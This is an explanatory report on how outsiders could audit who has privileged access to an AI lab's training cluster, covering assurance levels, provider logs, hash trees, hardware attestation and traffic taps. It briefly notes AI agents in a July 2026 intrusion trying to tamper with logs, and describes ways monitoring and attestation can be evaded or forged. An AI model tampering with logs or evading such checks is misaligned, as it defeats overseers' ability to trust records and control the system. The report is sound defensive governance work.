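The lab has to agree to live tests in advance, since they would otherwise be attempted break-ins. If it also knows which identities the auditor will use, it could fix those accounts and leave the rest. The auditor should therefore choose the identities at random shortly before the test.

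In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and keep them secure. In October, it described a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They suggest that labs will let outsiders attack their internal systems, though neither exercise set out to list who had permissions.

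The table compares the designs on a fully managed cluster. The entries are inferences, and nobody has published costs for any of them.

| Design | Cost | Coverage | Secrecy | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scan by the provider | Mostly the initial software | Every rule the provider enforces, but not everyone behind a group or in the lab's scheduler | Lab reveals nothing new. Provider builds a map of routes to the weights. | Provider's staff and software |
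| Joint reconciliation | Staff time at both companies, especially the lab | Potentially every layer | Provider learns the lab's groups and users, or codes for them | Lab's records and answers |
| Outside auditor with provider data | Probably the highest | Same layers as the scan | A third organisation holds the map | Provider's extract and the auditor's skill and honesty |
| Agreed live tests | Preparation for each test | Only the identities and routes tested | Lab reveals little beyond the result | The cluster behaving normally during the test |

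A large audit could combine these methods. The scan would find the shared identity J, the lab would name the people who can use it, and an outside auditor would check the match and run live tests on the doubtful cases. The scan would find very little on bare machines. The auditor could still run live tests there, but the lab would have to give her the accounts.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust. In January 2026 they estimated when each level might be ready and what the audits would cost, though they call the cost estimates very uncertain.

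| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of the AI system, written statements, list of key staff. | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Internal documents, samples of logs, compute records, interviews. | Negligence and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled systems, or long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
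| AAL-3, high | Several years. Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring. | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

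The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The costs are for audits that also test AI models and examine how a company makes decisions, so an audit of access alone should cost less.

The levels describe independent audits, so a provider's scan has no level of its own, but it could supply evidence for an audit at any level. If an outside auditor accepted the lab's list of who has access without testing it, the result would belong at AAL-1. Joint reconciliation would provide little more assurance if the lab exported its own records and nobody independent tested them.

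An outside auditor who worked from provider data for several months would come closer to AAL-2, where conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence. AAL-2 allows auditors to assume that the areas they sample are representative, which would be a mistake for privileged access. A full count of privileged entitlements would remove the need for that assumption without requiring the rest of AAL-3.

A continuous scan could provide part of the monitoring for AAL-3 if its results went to an auditor with authority to examine any system at the lab. AAL-4 also involves tamper-evident logs, signed statements from the hardware, and attacks on the verification system itself. Unannounced live tests would fit AAL-4 but would not be enough on their own to reach it.

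Bodkin and colleagues describe the scope at AAL-2 and above as the broadest in the literature they know. They contrast it with AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets conditions for outside evaluations. AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the people involved. An evaluation could therefore meet the standard even if no one checked who controls the training cluster.

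### Audits so far

Searches up to early November 2026 found no published audit that claims AAL-2 or higher. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AAL-1 resembled the outside testing that labs already used when the levels first appeared. Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that his new institute planned audit pilots.

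METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Some of the evidence wasn't public, and all of that evidence came from Anthropic. METR lists three kinds: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

In a later, deeper review from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to data on Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The review lasted about 11 weeks, long enough for AAL-2, and included some of the access that level requires. But METR was investigating how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed to that, which an auditor could do without finding out who can delete a checkpoint.

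Outsiders can't check much of the work either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, an audit can still qualify with a shortened public report if the company's board and executives see the full one.

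By mid-October 2026, while that review was still under way, Anthropic had separately given METR the kind of access that a deeper audit would need. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information. METR cannot access customer data or the design of the models, according to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, whereas an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system.

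OpenAI has signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. They have yet to report, and their planned work concerns how models behave and whether safeguards catch them.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that a small team can cover a whole lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he compares the six METR researchers' work with audits he has seen of large computer systems. He argues that two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His criticism is strongest for work that requires people to read documents. Software can compare 4,000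 entitlements with a list in one pass, so a small team could cover all of them if it had the extracts. The six researchers' own accounts would have to be on Anthropic's list.

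## Evidence that does not come from the lab

Comparing entitlements with an access list proves little if the lab supplied both, so an auditor needs evidence that the lab could not have written or altered. The provider's logs already contain some of this evidence. Other kinds depend on cryptography, the chips themselves, or devices attached to the network cables.

### The provider's own logs

Every request to create a machine, edit a policy or take on a role passes through the control plane. A provider that runs the control plane can record these requests as they arrive, and the lab can add an entry to that record only by making a request.

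The defaults determine how much the provider records. Amazon's cloud automatically keeps a 90-day record of administrative actions, which customers can't edit or turn off. It records reads and writes of individual stored files only if the customer turns this on and pays for it. Google's cloud also always records administrative changes, but for most services it records access to data only if the customer enables this. In the example, Amazon's default record would show the service identity J taking on the role C, but not what J then did to the checkpoints using that role.

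In Kubernetes, whoever runs the API server chooses how much detail the audit log records, and if they set no audit policy, Kubernetes logs nothing. The lowest logging level records the user, the time, the action and the object, so an auditor could learn that alice@example.com edited a role but not which permission she added. Higher levels also record the content of the request.

Lab administrators with the right permission can stop the optional logs. In Amazon's cloud, the command to stop a log is an administrative action, so it stays in the default record for 90 days. An auditor should search for these commands and treat the permission to issue them as privileged access.

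A log of rule changes can also show whether an extract is complete. Suppose the provider's extract on 1 March contains 4,000 entitlements, and during March the log records 120 additions and 90 removals. The extract on 1 April should contain 4,030 specific entitlements. If it contains 4,031, someone gained a permission through a change missing from the log. This test is an inference from how the records fit together, and it needs no information from the lab. It works only for layers where the provider has both the rules and the log.

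Control-plane logs are the most mature evidence in this section, since cloud companies have sold logging services for years. Their main weakness is that the provider's staff, or an intruder with staff permissions, might be able to alter them.

### Detecting changes to old records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash tree uses these properties to protect a whole log.

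For a log with eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating this leaves two hashes and then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. If the provider sends the root to an outside auditor every hour, it can't later alter an entry without producing a root that differs from the auditor's copy.

The auditor can check one entry without the whole log. For entry 3 in a log of eight, the provider gives her that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She computes the root from these and compares it with her copy. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's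 entries in the same order.

The lab could use the same method for its access lists by sending the auditor the root of its full list of group members every night, without revealing any names. It would add a random value to each entry before hashing so that she could not guess a name and test it. If she later asked who belonged to "platform-admins" on 3 March, the lab could not pass off a list it had edited in April. If the list is alphabetical, the lab can also prove that a person was absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the name would fall between.

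The log's hash tree does not show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. The tree would preserve a record naming Alice even if an agent had signed in with her credential, and it would preserve the lab's list of administrators even if the lab had left six of them off. The provider could also keep two versions of the log and send a different root to each auditor, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive.

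A hash tree also can't restore a deleted entry. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion tried to tamper with logs. An outside copy of the tree's root would have exposed a successful deletion, but investigators would have needed a copy of the log itself to find out what was missing.

Tamper-evident logging is old and cheap. Web browsers rely on public hash-tree logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates. Amazon offers customers a simpler version, signing an hourly file of hashes that includes the hash of the previous file.

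### Proving which program is running

Logs record what happened under the access rules. With remote attestation, an auditor can check which program is applying the rules now. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including from its administrator. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how it works. She wrote the piece during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In outline:

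1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into a record called a measurement.
2. The auditor sends a random number, so that nobody can answer her with an old report.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature, then compares the measurement with the one she expects for the agreed program.

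Suppose the lab encrypts team 3's checkpoints and gives the key only to a small gatekeeper program in such an environment. The program releases the key only to the 22 listed principals. If the measurement covers both the program and the list, the auditor knows that this program is enforcing this list without relying on the lab's description. Gloria Z discusses similar gates for AI services, including one that withholds the key to a model's weights until the model's owner has checked the attestation. Applying the idea to a training cluster is an inference.

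The measurement might leave out something important, such as settings that change what the program does. Gloria Z notes that an outside security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found such omissions to be a common source of weaknesses. For an access audit, the worst omission would be the list of names. If the gatekeeper gets team 3's membership from the lab's identity provider, attestation shows only that the right program is applying whatever list the lab sends.

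Attackers may also be able to change the software after it starts. Companies that build private AI services try to prevent this by leaving out everything the service doesn't need, including SSH, the usual tool for signing in to a machine remotely. If a lab removed SSH from its training machines, nobody could use it to reach the checkpoints without appearing in the Kubernetes log. But engineers often sign in to these machines to find out why a job has failed, so a lab may be reluctant to remove it.

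An attestation also covers only the environment that produced it. The machine's operator could start a second environment beside it without the monitoring software. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The equivalent problem for access is a second copy of the weights. If someone made a copy before the lab installed the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper can't stop anyone from reading it.

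### What the provider gives up

The isolation that protects the gatekeeper from the lab's administrators can also hide the lab's work from the provider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that secure enclaves can stop a cloud provider from seeing a computation and can also produce a signed statement that the customer's chosen code ran.

If the lab moved its training on a fully managed cluster into trusted execution environments, the provider would lose much of its ability to see what happens on the machines, though it could still read the Kubernetes rules and cloud policies that it enforces from outside. To replace some of the lost information, the two companies could agree that the attested software must include a program that logs sign-ins and sends the records to the provider. The provider could then verify that this program was running.

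Someone with physical access to a server may be able to forge its attestations, the signed statements that its protections are on, which affects who should trust them. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protections of the latest Intel and AMD processors. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot, and also needs control of the operating system's kernel. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker can extract the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, the attacker can run AI work without protection on NVIDIA's chips while still producing attestations that the protection is on.

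Faking an attestation by tampering with the hardware requires opening the server. On a rented cluster, the provider's staff can do that more easily than the lab's, so the provider can trust an attestation about the lab's software more than the lab can trust one about the provider. An outside auditor would have to consider that the provider might have faked the attestation. If the lab owns its cluster, its own staff have physical access, and the auditor would also need seals, cameras or guards.

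Everyone also has to trust the manufacturers. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify a chip's key could produce valid statements about software that never ran. A provider checking a customer might accept this risk, since it already depends on NVIDIA and Intel for its business, but two rival governments probably would not.

### Attestation across many chips

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so protecting one chip at a time isn't enough. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that NVIDIA's H100 chips did not protect the direct links between them, so secure traffic had to pass through the host computer. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypted those links, but no cloud company yet offered it in confidential mode.

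*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training speed with the protection on and off, using one machine with eight B200 chips. The protection lengthened each training step by 13% for a model with 41 billion weights, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The increase was 11% for a model of a different design, and 24% when the 41-billion-weight model used a more compact number format. Almost all of the extra time went on encrypting traffic between the chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not test whether the protection works.

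If confidential mode adds 13% to training time, a 60-day run would take about 68 days. A run on many machines might slow down more, because chips usually exchange data directly with the network, but confidential mode forces that data through each machine's main processor. Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but did not measure training across machines.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) examined what a customer can verify on a machine with eight of the newer B300 chips. The provider can divide the chips among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. A customer can check its own isolated environment, the state of each of its chips, and whether the links between them appear healthy. It can't check the program that created the groups or the tables that determine where traffic between chips can go, so it has to trust whoever runs the host machine for both.

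This gap matters less when a provider audits a lab, because the provider runs that program itself. An outside auditor would have to take the provider's word for it. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential computing. They had the machine for a limited time and confirmed fast links between two protected chips, but a software fault stopped them from running the full test on all eight.

NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends protection to a whole rack of 72 chips. Customers can check that the processors, network cards, firmware and running workload match approved versions. NVIDIA also promises to protect the workload from the cloud provider. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft Azure among the companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Some of the providers best placed to audit labs are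 therefore preparing to see less of their customers' work.

These are the manufacturer's claims about its own product. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists a June talk on NVIDIA's method for attesting several machines, and describes it as a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as one system. A run on 10,000 chips would occupy at least 139 racks of 72 chips. An auditor would have to collect an attestation from each rack and confirm that no other machine could join the run or read its checkpoints.

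By late 2026, attestation is available for single machines and is becoming available for whole racks. A gatekeeper for checkpoints needs only one ordinary protected machine, so a lab could build the gatekeeper well before it could attest a whole training run.

### Proofs about a hidden policy

A lab may be willing to prove that its access rules meet a standard but not to reveal them. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without disclosing the data. The lab would give the auditor a hash of its configuration, then prove that the configuration with that hash satisfies a public rule, such as "no researcher outside team 3 can write to team 3's folder".

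The permission-flow model suggests a compact way to do this. The lab doesn't have to prove every round of the union rule. It can prepare a hidden table, T, in which T(y) is a set of permissions for each entity y. For a researcher r on another team, it proves that:

- T(y) includes every permission that y has now.
- If a flow from x to y is already on, or r could turn it on using permissions in T(r), then T(y) includes everything in T(x).
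- T(r) doesn't include the right to write to team 3's folder.

The first two conditions guarantee that r can never gain a permission outside T(r). Any sequence of moves that gave someone a permission outside the table must include a first such move, and the second condition rules that move out. With the third condition, it follows that r cannot gain access to the folder. For the largest real configuration that Hu and Khurshid tested, T would have at most 709,326 entries. This scheme is an inference from their model and shares its limits, including its treatment of denials.

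The usual objection to zero-knowledge proofs is that they take too much computation. Gloria Z writes that proving which AI model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. A proof about permissions should take much less computation, because checking a table with fewer than a million entries is a far smaller calculation than running a large model. Wildcards, conditions and several authorisation layers would increase the computation needed.

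The proof also covers only the configuration that was hashed, and the lab could have hashed an acceptable set of rules that no system uses. Attestation could close this gap if the gatekeeper reported the hash of the rules it was applying. The provider could sign the hash for rules that it enforces itself. An outside auditor could then verify that nobody on another team can reach the folder, and neither company would have to show her all the routes to the weights.

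A trusted execution environment could run the same check with ordinary software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes using one to run only code that both parties have approved, without showing either party the other's secrets. The lab would load its configuration, the agreed program would search it for escalation paths, and the environment would output only the result. This would be faster and easier to build than a zero-knowledge proof, but both parties would have to trust the hardware.

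### Recording the cluster's traffic

A separate line of research is about how to determine what a cluster has computed. Most of it concerns treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

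The most detailed design for intercepting traffic comes from MIRI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, calls the party that operates the cluster the prover and the party that wants evidence the verifier. Neither trusts the other's computers. The check works as follows:

1. A simple device called a tap, attached to the cables that enter and leave a group of machines, hashes all the traffic without interpreting it.
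2. A fibre splitter sends the same hashes to both parties. The prover recomputes them to confirm that the tap is sending out nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original traffic, along with a list of what each part contained.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching traffic inside a sealed facility on its own site.
5. Each party's computers in the facility check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the declared computation. A result leaves only if both sides' computers agree on it.

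If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so the two parties investigate.

The fifth step concerns computation, but according to Cankaya, the tap also captures remote sign-ins, file transfers and the messages that manage jobs. People and programs generate this traffic when they use their permissions. Sign-ins are usually encrypted, so reading them later would require the prover to keep the keys for each session.

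*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and replaces the spare fields in each packet with random numbers that the two parties generate together, because a cheating prover could otherwise hide messages in those fields. It is meant to stop the prover from secretly moving the results of an undeclared job out of the building, but it would not directly detect the job.

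The verifier can check a small sample because the hashes fix the record in advance. If a fraction p of the records are false and she checks k at random, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability. That suits a treaty, where a violation large enough to matter would leave many false records. But a random sample would probably miss a single improper sign-in or undeclared entitlement, because 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one false record in a million. An access auditor should therefore examine every sign-in to the machines that hold checkpoints.

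On a rented cluster, the provider owns the cables that carry the lab's jobs, so it could install the taps and act as the verifier, with the lab as the prover. If an outside auditor distrusted both companies, the provider and the lab would together be the prover. Taps at the edge of the cluster would capture relatively little of a training run, because most of its traffic stays inside. Cankaya regards the internal links as harder and more expensive to tap.

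Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly a few months' pay for a small engineering team, plus fairly cheap parts. Baker and colleagues warn that the methods based on chips, taps and sensors can probably be evaded until research on them advances substantially.

### Matching jobs to the people who started them

Traffic records can show that a job ran, but not whether the person who started it had permission. An auditor can check this by comparing the traffic records with the scheduler's record of who submitted the job and the agreed list of who may submit jobs. This use of traffic records is an inference, because none of the traffic proposals was written for it.

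| Evidence from traffic or chip use | Scheduler's record | What the auditor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| A job ran | Someone on the list submitted it | Whether anyone else could have used that account |
| A job ran | Someone not on the list submitted it | Whether the list is incomplete or the person gained access improperly |
| A job ran | No submission | Whether someone bypassed the scheduler or deleted the record |
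| No job ran | Someone submitted one | Whether the job failed or the record is false |

This evidence adds most in the third row. Suppose an administrator copies J's credential from a running job, signs in directly to 100 machines at night, and starts a fine-tuning run. Neither the scheduler nor the Kubernetes audit log has a record of the run. But the chips are busy, power use rises, and a tap on the machines' outside links has hashed the sign-in. The auditor learns that someone can run jobs without the scheduler. If the lab's answer to "Who can run code as J?" covered only the scheduler's 400 users, she now knows it was incomplete.

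The auditor can begin without network taps. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler check, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier confirms that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to allow a violation. The provider of a rented cluster already has much of the data for this. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the lab's scheduler accounts for 99% of the hours in which the chips were busy, up to 72,000 chip-hours remain, enough to run 100 chips for the whole month. That is far too little for a frontier training run but could be plenty for fine-tuning.

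A job from a valid account passes all these checks, even if a thief is using the account or its owner is running something for a friend. The traffic also shows only permissions that someone has used, so it can reveal names missing from an access list but can't confirm that the list is complete.

Lab staff may know things about access that the logs don't record. For example, an engineer could tell the auditor that six people share an administrator account that every log lists under one name. Staff may give such evidence without the approval of the lab's leaders. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the easiest of their six sources to set up, although the results depend on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are.

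## Can the lab's own reports be left out?

A provider that wanted to name everyone with access to a lab's cluster, without asking the lab, would need an argument like this:

1. Every route to the cluster crosses a point the provider controls.
2. The rules the provider reads at that point are the rules its systems enforce.
3. Each credential that those rules accept stands for a known person or service.
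4. The finding stays true until the next audit.

If all four premises were true, the provider could read its own access rules, identify the holder of each credential and produce a complete list of everyone with access. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so the premises and most of the replies below are inferences. They concern a fully managed cluster, since on bare machines the lab enforces nearly all the rules itself.

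### Every route crosses a point the provider controls

The lab's staff usually work outside the provider's building, where the chips are, so their commands have to arrive over the provider's network. On a managed cluster, most of those commands also go through the API server that the provider runs. Avoiding both would require physical access to the building, which the provider also controls.

But routes can merge before they reach the provider. In the example of the 400 researchers, everyone sends jobs to the lab's own scheduler, which passes them on under the service identity J. All 400 routes cross the provider's API server, but they look like a single route there.

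People can also influence training in ways that don't look like access to the provider's infrastructure. If an engineer edits a code library that training jobs download from another company's repository, the provider can see only the training job's download on its network. The record of who edited the library is in a system the provider can't read.

The lab may also rent clusters from several companies, each of which controls only the routes to its own machines. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a developer could split a training run among accounts or providers to avoid regulation, and argues that providers could probably detect this by sharing data. A provider might notice a checkpoint-sized file leaving for another company's cluster, but it couldn't tell who can read the copy there.

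A narrower version of the premise is defensible. The provider can claim to control every route by which a credential reaches its own hardware and storage, but it can't claim to know where each request began. It could extend the claim to code by requiring jobs to load software only from a store it hosts, because code edits would then also pass through a point it controls. Labs would probably resist this requirement, since their researchers change code all day.

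### The rules at that point are the rules in force

The provider's own software applies these access rules, so the provider doesn't need the lab to describe them. But a scheduler or file system behind that software may make further access decisions under rules the provider can't read. Whether this matters depends on whether both layers check the same credential.

Write O for the set of credentials that the provider's systems accept, and I for the set that the inner layer accepts. If a request has to present the same credential to both, the credentials that work are:

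O ∩ I

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". The result can't be larger than O, whatever the hidden inner rules contain. If the provider's systems accept 500 credentials, the provider can truthfully report that no more than 500 work, even if the inner layer rejects 100 of them. The provider's list may therefore include people who have no access, but it won't omit anyone who has it.

That limit fails when an inner layer replaces one credential with another, as the lab's scheduler does when it submits everyone's jobs as J. The provider should mark every place where one credential replaces many, and make no claim about how many people act through it.

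The provider's software may also fail to apply a rule as written. Microsoft discovered such a flaw in 2023 while investigating a stolen signing key.

### Each credential stands for a known person or service

The lab's identity provider links each credential to a person. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, confirm that a service in the compute provider's position can't determine for itself how thoroughly anyone checked the user's identity. Two well-known intrusions show what can happen when an issuer, the system that creates sign-in tokens, fails.

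In the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, intruders entered many networks through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network-management software. They then obtained certificates that organisations' token issuers used to sign tokens, and created tokens of their own. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls these tokens "unauthorized but valid". The intruders used them to impersonate real users, so a cloud provider's list of accounts could have been accurate while strangers were using those accounts.

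CISA recommends checking that every claim in a token has a matching entry in the identity provider's records. This can expose a thief who forges tokens outside the identity provider. It's less useful against a dishonest lab, which holds those records and could add a matching entry.

A provider can sometimes spot forged tokens on its own. During the same campaign, Microsoft noticed anomalous tokens arriving at its cloud, signed with customers' own certificates. One possible sign is an unusual lifetime. CISA says most organisations' tokens of this type last an hour, so one that lasts 24 hours is worth checking, though a careful forger would copy the normal settings.

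A cloud provider's own system for issuing access tokens can fail, as Microsoft's did in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the report of an official US inquiry, describes how a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but it also opened business and government accounts because of a flaw in Microsoft's software that an audit of the written rules would have missed.

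The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a detailed access log that it had paid extra for. By March 2024, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still couldn't explain how the group had obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had checked for tokens that didn't match the way it created them.

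If a provider replaces the lab's identity provider with its own, everyone has to trust the provider's keys instead of the lab's. Requiring evidence from both would be safer, because a forged token from either issuer wouldn't be enough on its own.

Even when a sign-in token is genuine, the person using it may not be the employee it was issued to. In 2021 the same group captured a token through an engineer's compromised device and used it to pass as that engineer on Microsoft's corporate network.

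### The finding stays true until the next audit

A lab's internal tool may grant a permission for two hours and then remove it. If the provider takes one snapshot at a random moment in a 30-day month, the chance of catching that permission is 2/720, or about 0.3%. Taking a snapshot at a random moment every day raises the chance to only 1 in 12.

A log of every change works better than more snapshots. For the rules it enforces, the provider can use its log to list everyone who had a permission at any time in March, not just on the day of the audit.

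The log has to be kept until someone reads it. Microsoft dated the start of the 2023 intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because such logs were normally kept for only 30 days. A provider that audited every 90 days and kept its logs for 30 could not reconstruct the first 60 days of each period.

Group membership is harder to audit without the lab's reports. If the lab adds an engineer to "platform-admins" for two hours in its own identity provider, the compute provider's access rules stay the same, and the compute provider's log contains nothing about her unless she signs in.

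A token can also remain valid after the lab revokes the permissions behind it. If the lab removes the engineer from the group at two o'clock but her token doesn't expire until nearly three, she may still be able to act as an administrator until then.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Access permissions can change within hours. The provider can keep up with changes to the rules it enforces, but to know who belongs to the lab's groups, it needs either a live copy of the lab's membership list, which still relies on the lab's reporting, or its own register of members.

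### One account, ten people

Three invented cases help show how much of the argument still holds after these objections. In the simplest, ten on-call engineers share an account called "night-ops", which can delete checkpoints. The provider's list has one entry for the account, and it correctly states what the account can do. But nine of the engineers are missing from the list because the premise that each credential stands for a known person is false.

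The provider's records might reveal the sharing. CISA suggests looking for "impossible travel", where one account signs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have traveled between them in that time. It cautions that virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else, cause false alarms. The check would also miss ten engineers who share an account while working shifts in the same office.

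A hardware key, a small device that a person plugs in to sign in, would limit account sharing but not end it. Ten people in different cities can use the same password at once, but they would have to pass a key from hand to hand. If the lab registered ten keys to the account, the provider would at least know how many there were.

### An accurate list with someone missing

Maya, an engineer, is on the list of people who can download checkpoints, but her director isn't. He asks her for a copy, and she downloads one with her own account and key, then gives it to him.

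All four premises are true in this case. Maya's request crossed the provider's systems, they applied the right rule, the credential was hers, and nothing changed between audits. The list is also accurate, yet the director has the weights. The provider has established who can act on its hardware, but not who can get someone else to act there for them.

The auditor could add everyone who can give Maya instructions, but then the chief executive would appear on every list, and the result would look much like the company's organisation chart. This is a serious limitation if the audit is meant to find out whether a few leaders could misuse the cluster, because leaders rarely need credentials of their own.

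A rule that two people must approve each download would help, and the provider could enforce it. The director would then have to persuade or order a second person to cooperate, though the provider still wouldn't learn that he had asked.

### A service that speaks for unnamed agents

The lab runs a service, G, that lets AI agents start jobs and read files. Hundreds of agents send it requests, and it passes them all to the cluster under its own identity. The provider can see that G made 30,000 requests yesterday, but not how many agents sent them or which people had set those agents to work.

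This resembles the shared account, but the lab may not know the answer either. The ten engineers will be the same people next week, so someone could ask them. An agent might exist for four minutes, and if G doesn't record which agent sent each request, no later investigation can recover it. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in July 2026 with the credential that many of its research workloads shared.

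The provider could refuse privileged requests unless each agent had its own credential naming the person responsible for that agent. The lab would presumably create those credentials, so the provider would rely on the lab to name the right person. Attestation could confirm that G runs an agreed program that labels every request, but not that the labels G receives are true.

Limiting what G can reach is more dependable than identifying everything behind it. As with J, if the provider's rules give G no route to the checkpoints, the auditor can rule out that path without identifying any of the agents. She would still have to check whether the agents had other credentials.

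### Which credentials can act on the hardware

In all three cases, the provider could tell which credentials worked, but not who was using them or why. It is therefore better to split "Who has access?" into separate claims about which credentials work, which people or services use them, and why.

A provider can establish the claim about credentials without the lab's word, for the layers it runs on a fully managed cluster. It would still need the lab's consent to use the records for an audit, but giving consent doesn't let the lab alter them. The list might include:

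- service identities such as J and G
- user accounts that the provider's rules name directly
- any token that places its holder in "platform-admins"
- the provider's own staff accounts and the logins for the machines' management controllers
- the key with which the lab's identity provider signs tokens

Whoever controls the signing key can create a token for any user or group that the cluster accepts from the lab. The intruders in 2020 used their victims' signing keys in the same way. The key is easy to overlook because nobody uses it to start a job, but an auditor should treat it as one of the most powerful credentials on the cluster.

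The "platform-admins" entry can cover any number of people, because the lab can add someone to the group at any time. To limit who is covered, the provider could keep a register of permitted users and refuse tokens for anyone else, even if the token has the right group name. Adding a person would then require a change to the register, which would appear in the provider's log. The log would therefore also show anyone who was added and removed between audits.

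The register wouldn't stop the lab from signing a token in Alice's name and giving it to Bob. So even if it showed that only 22 names can open a folder, more than 22 people might be able to open it.

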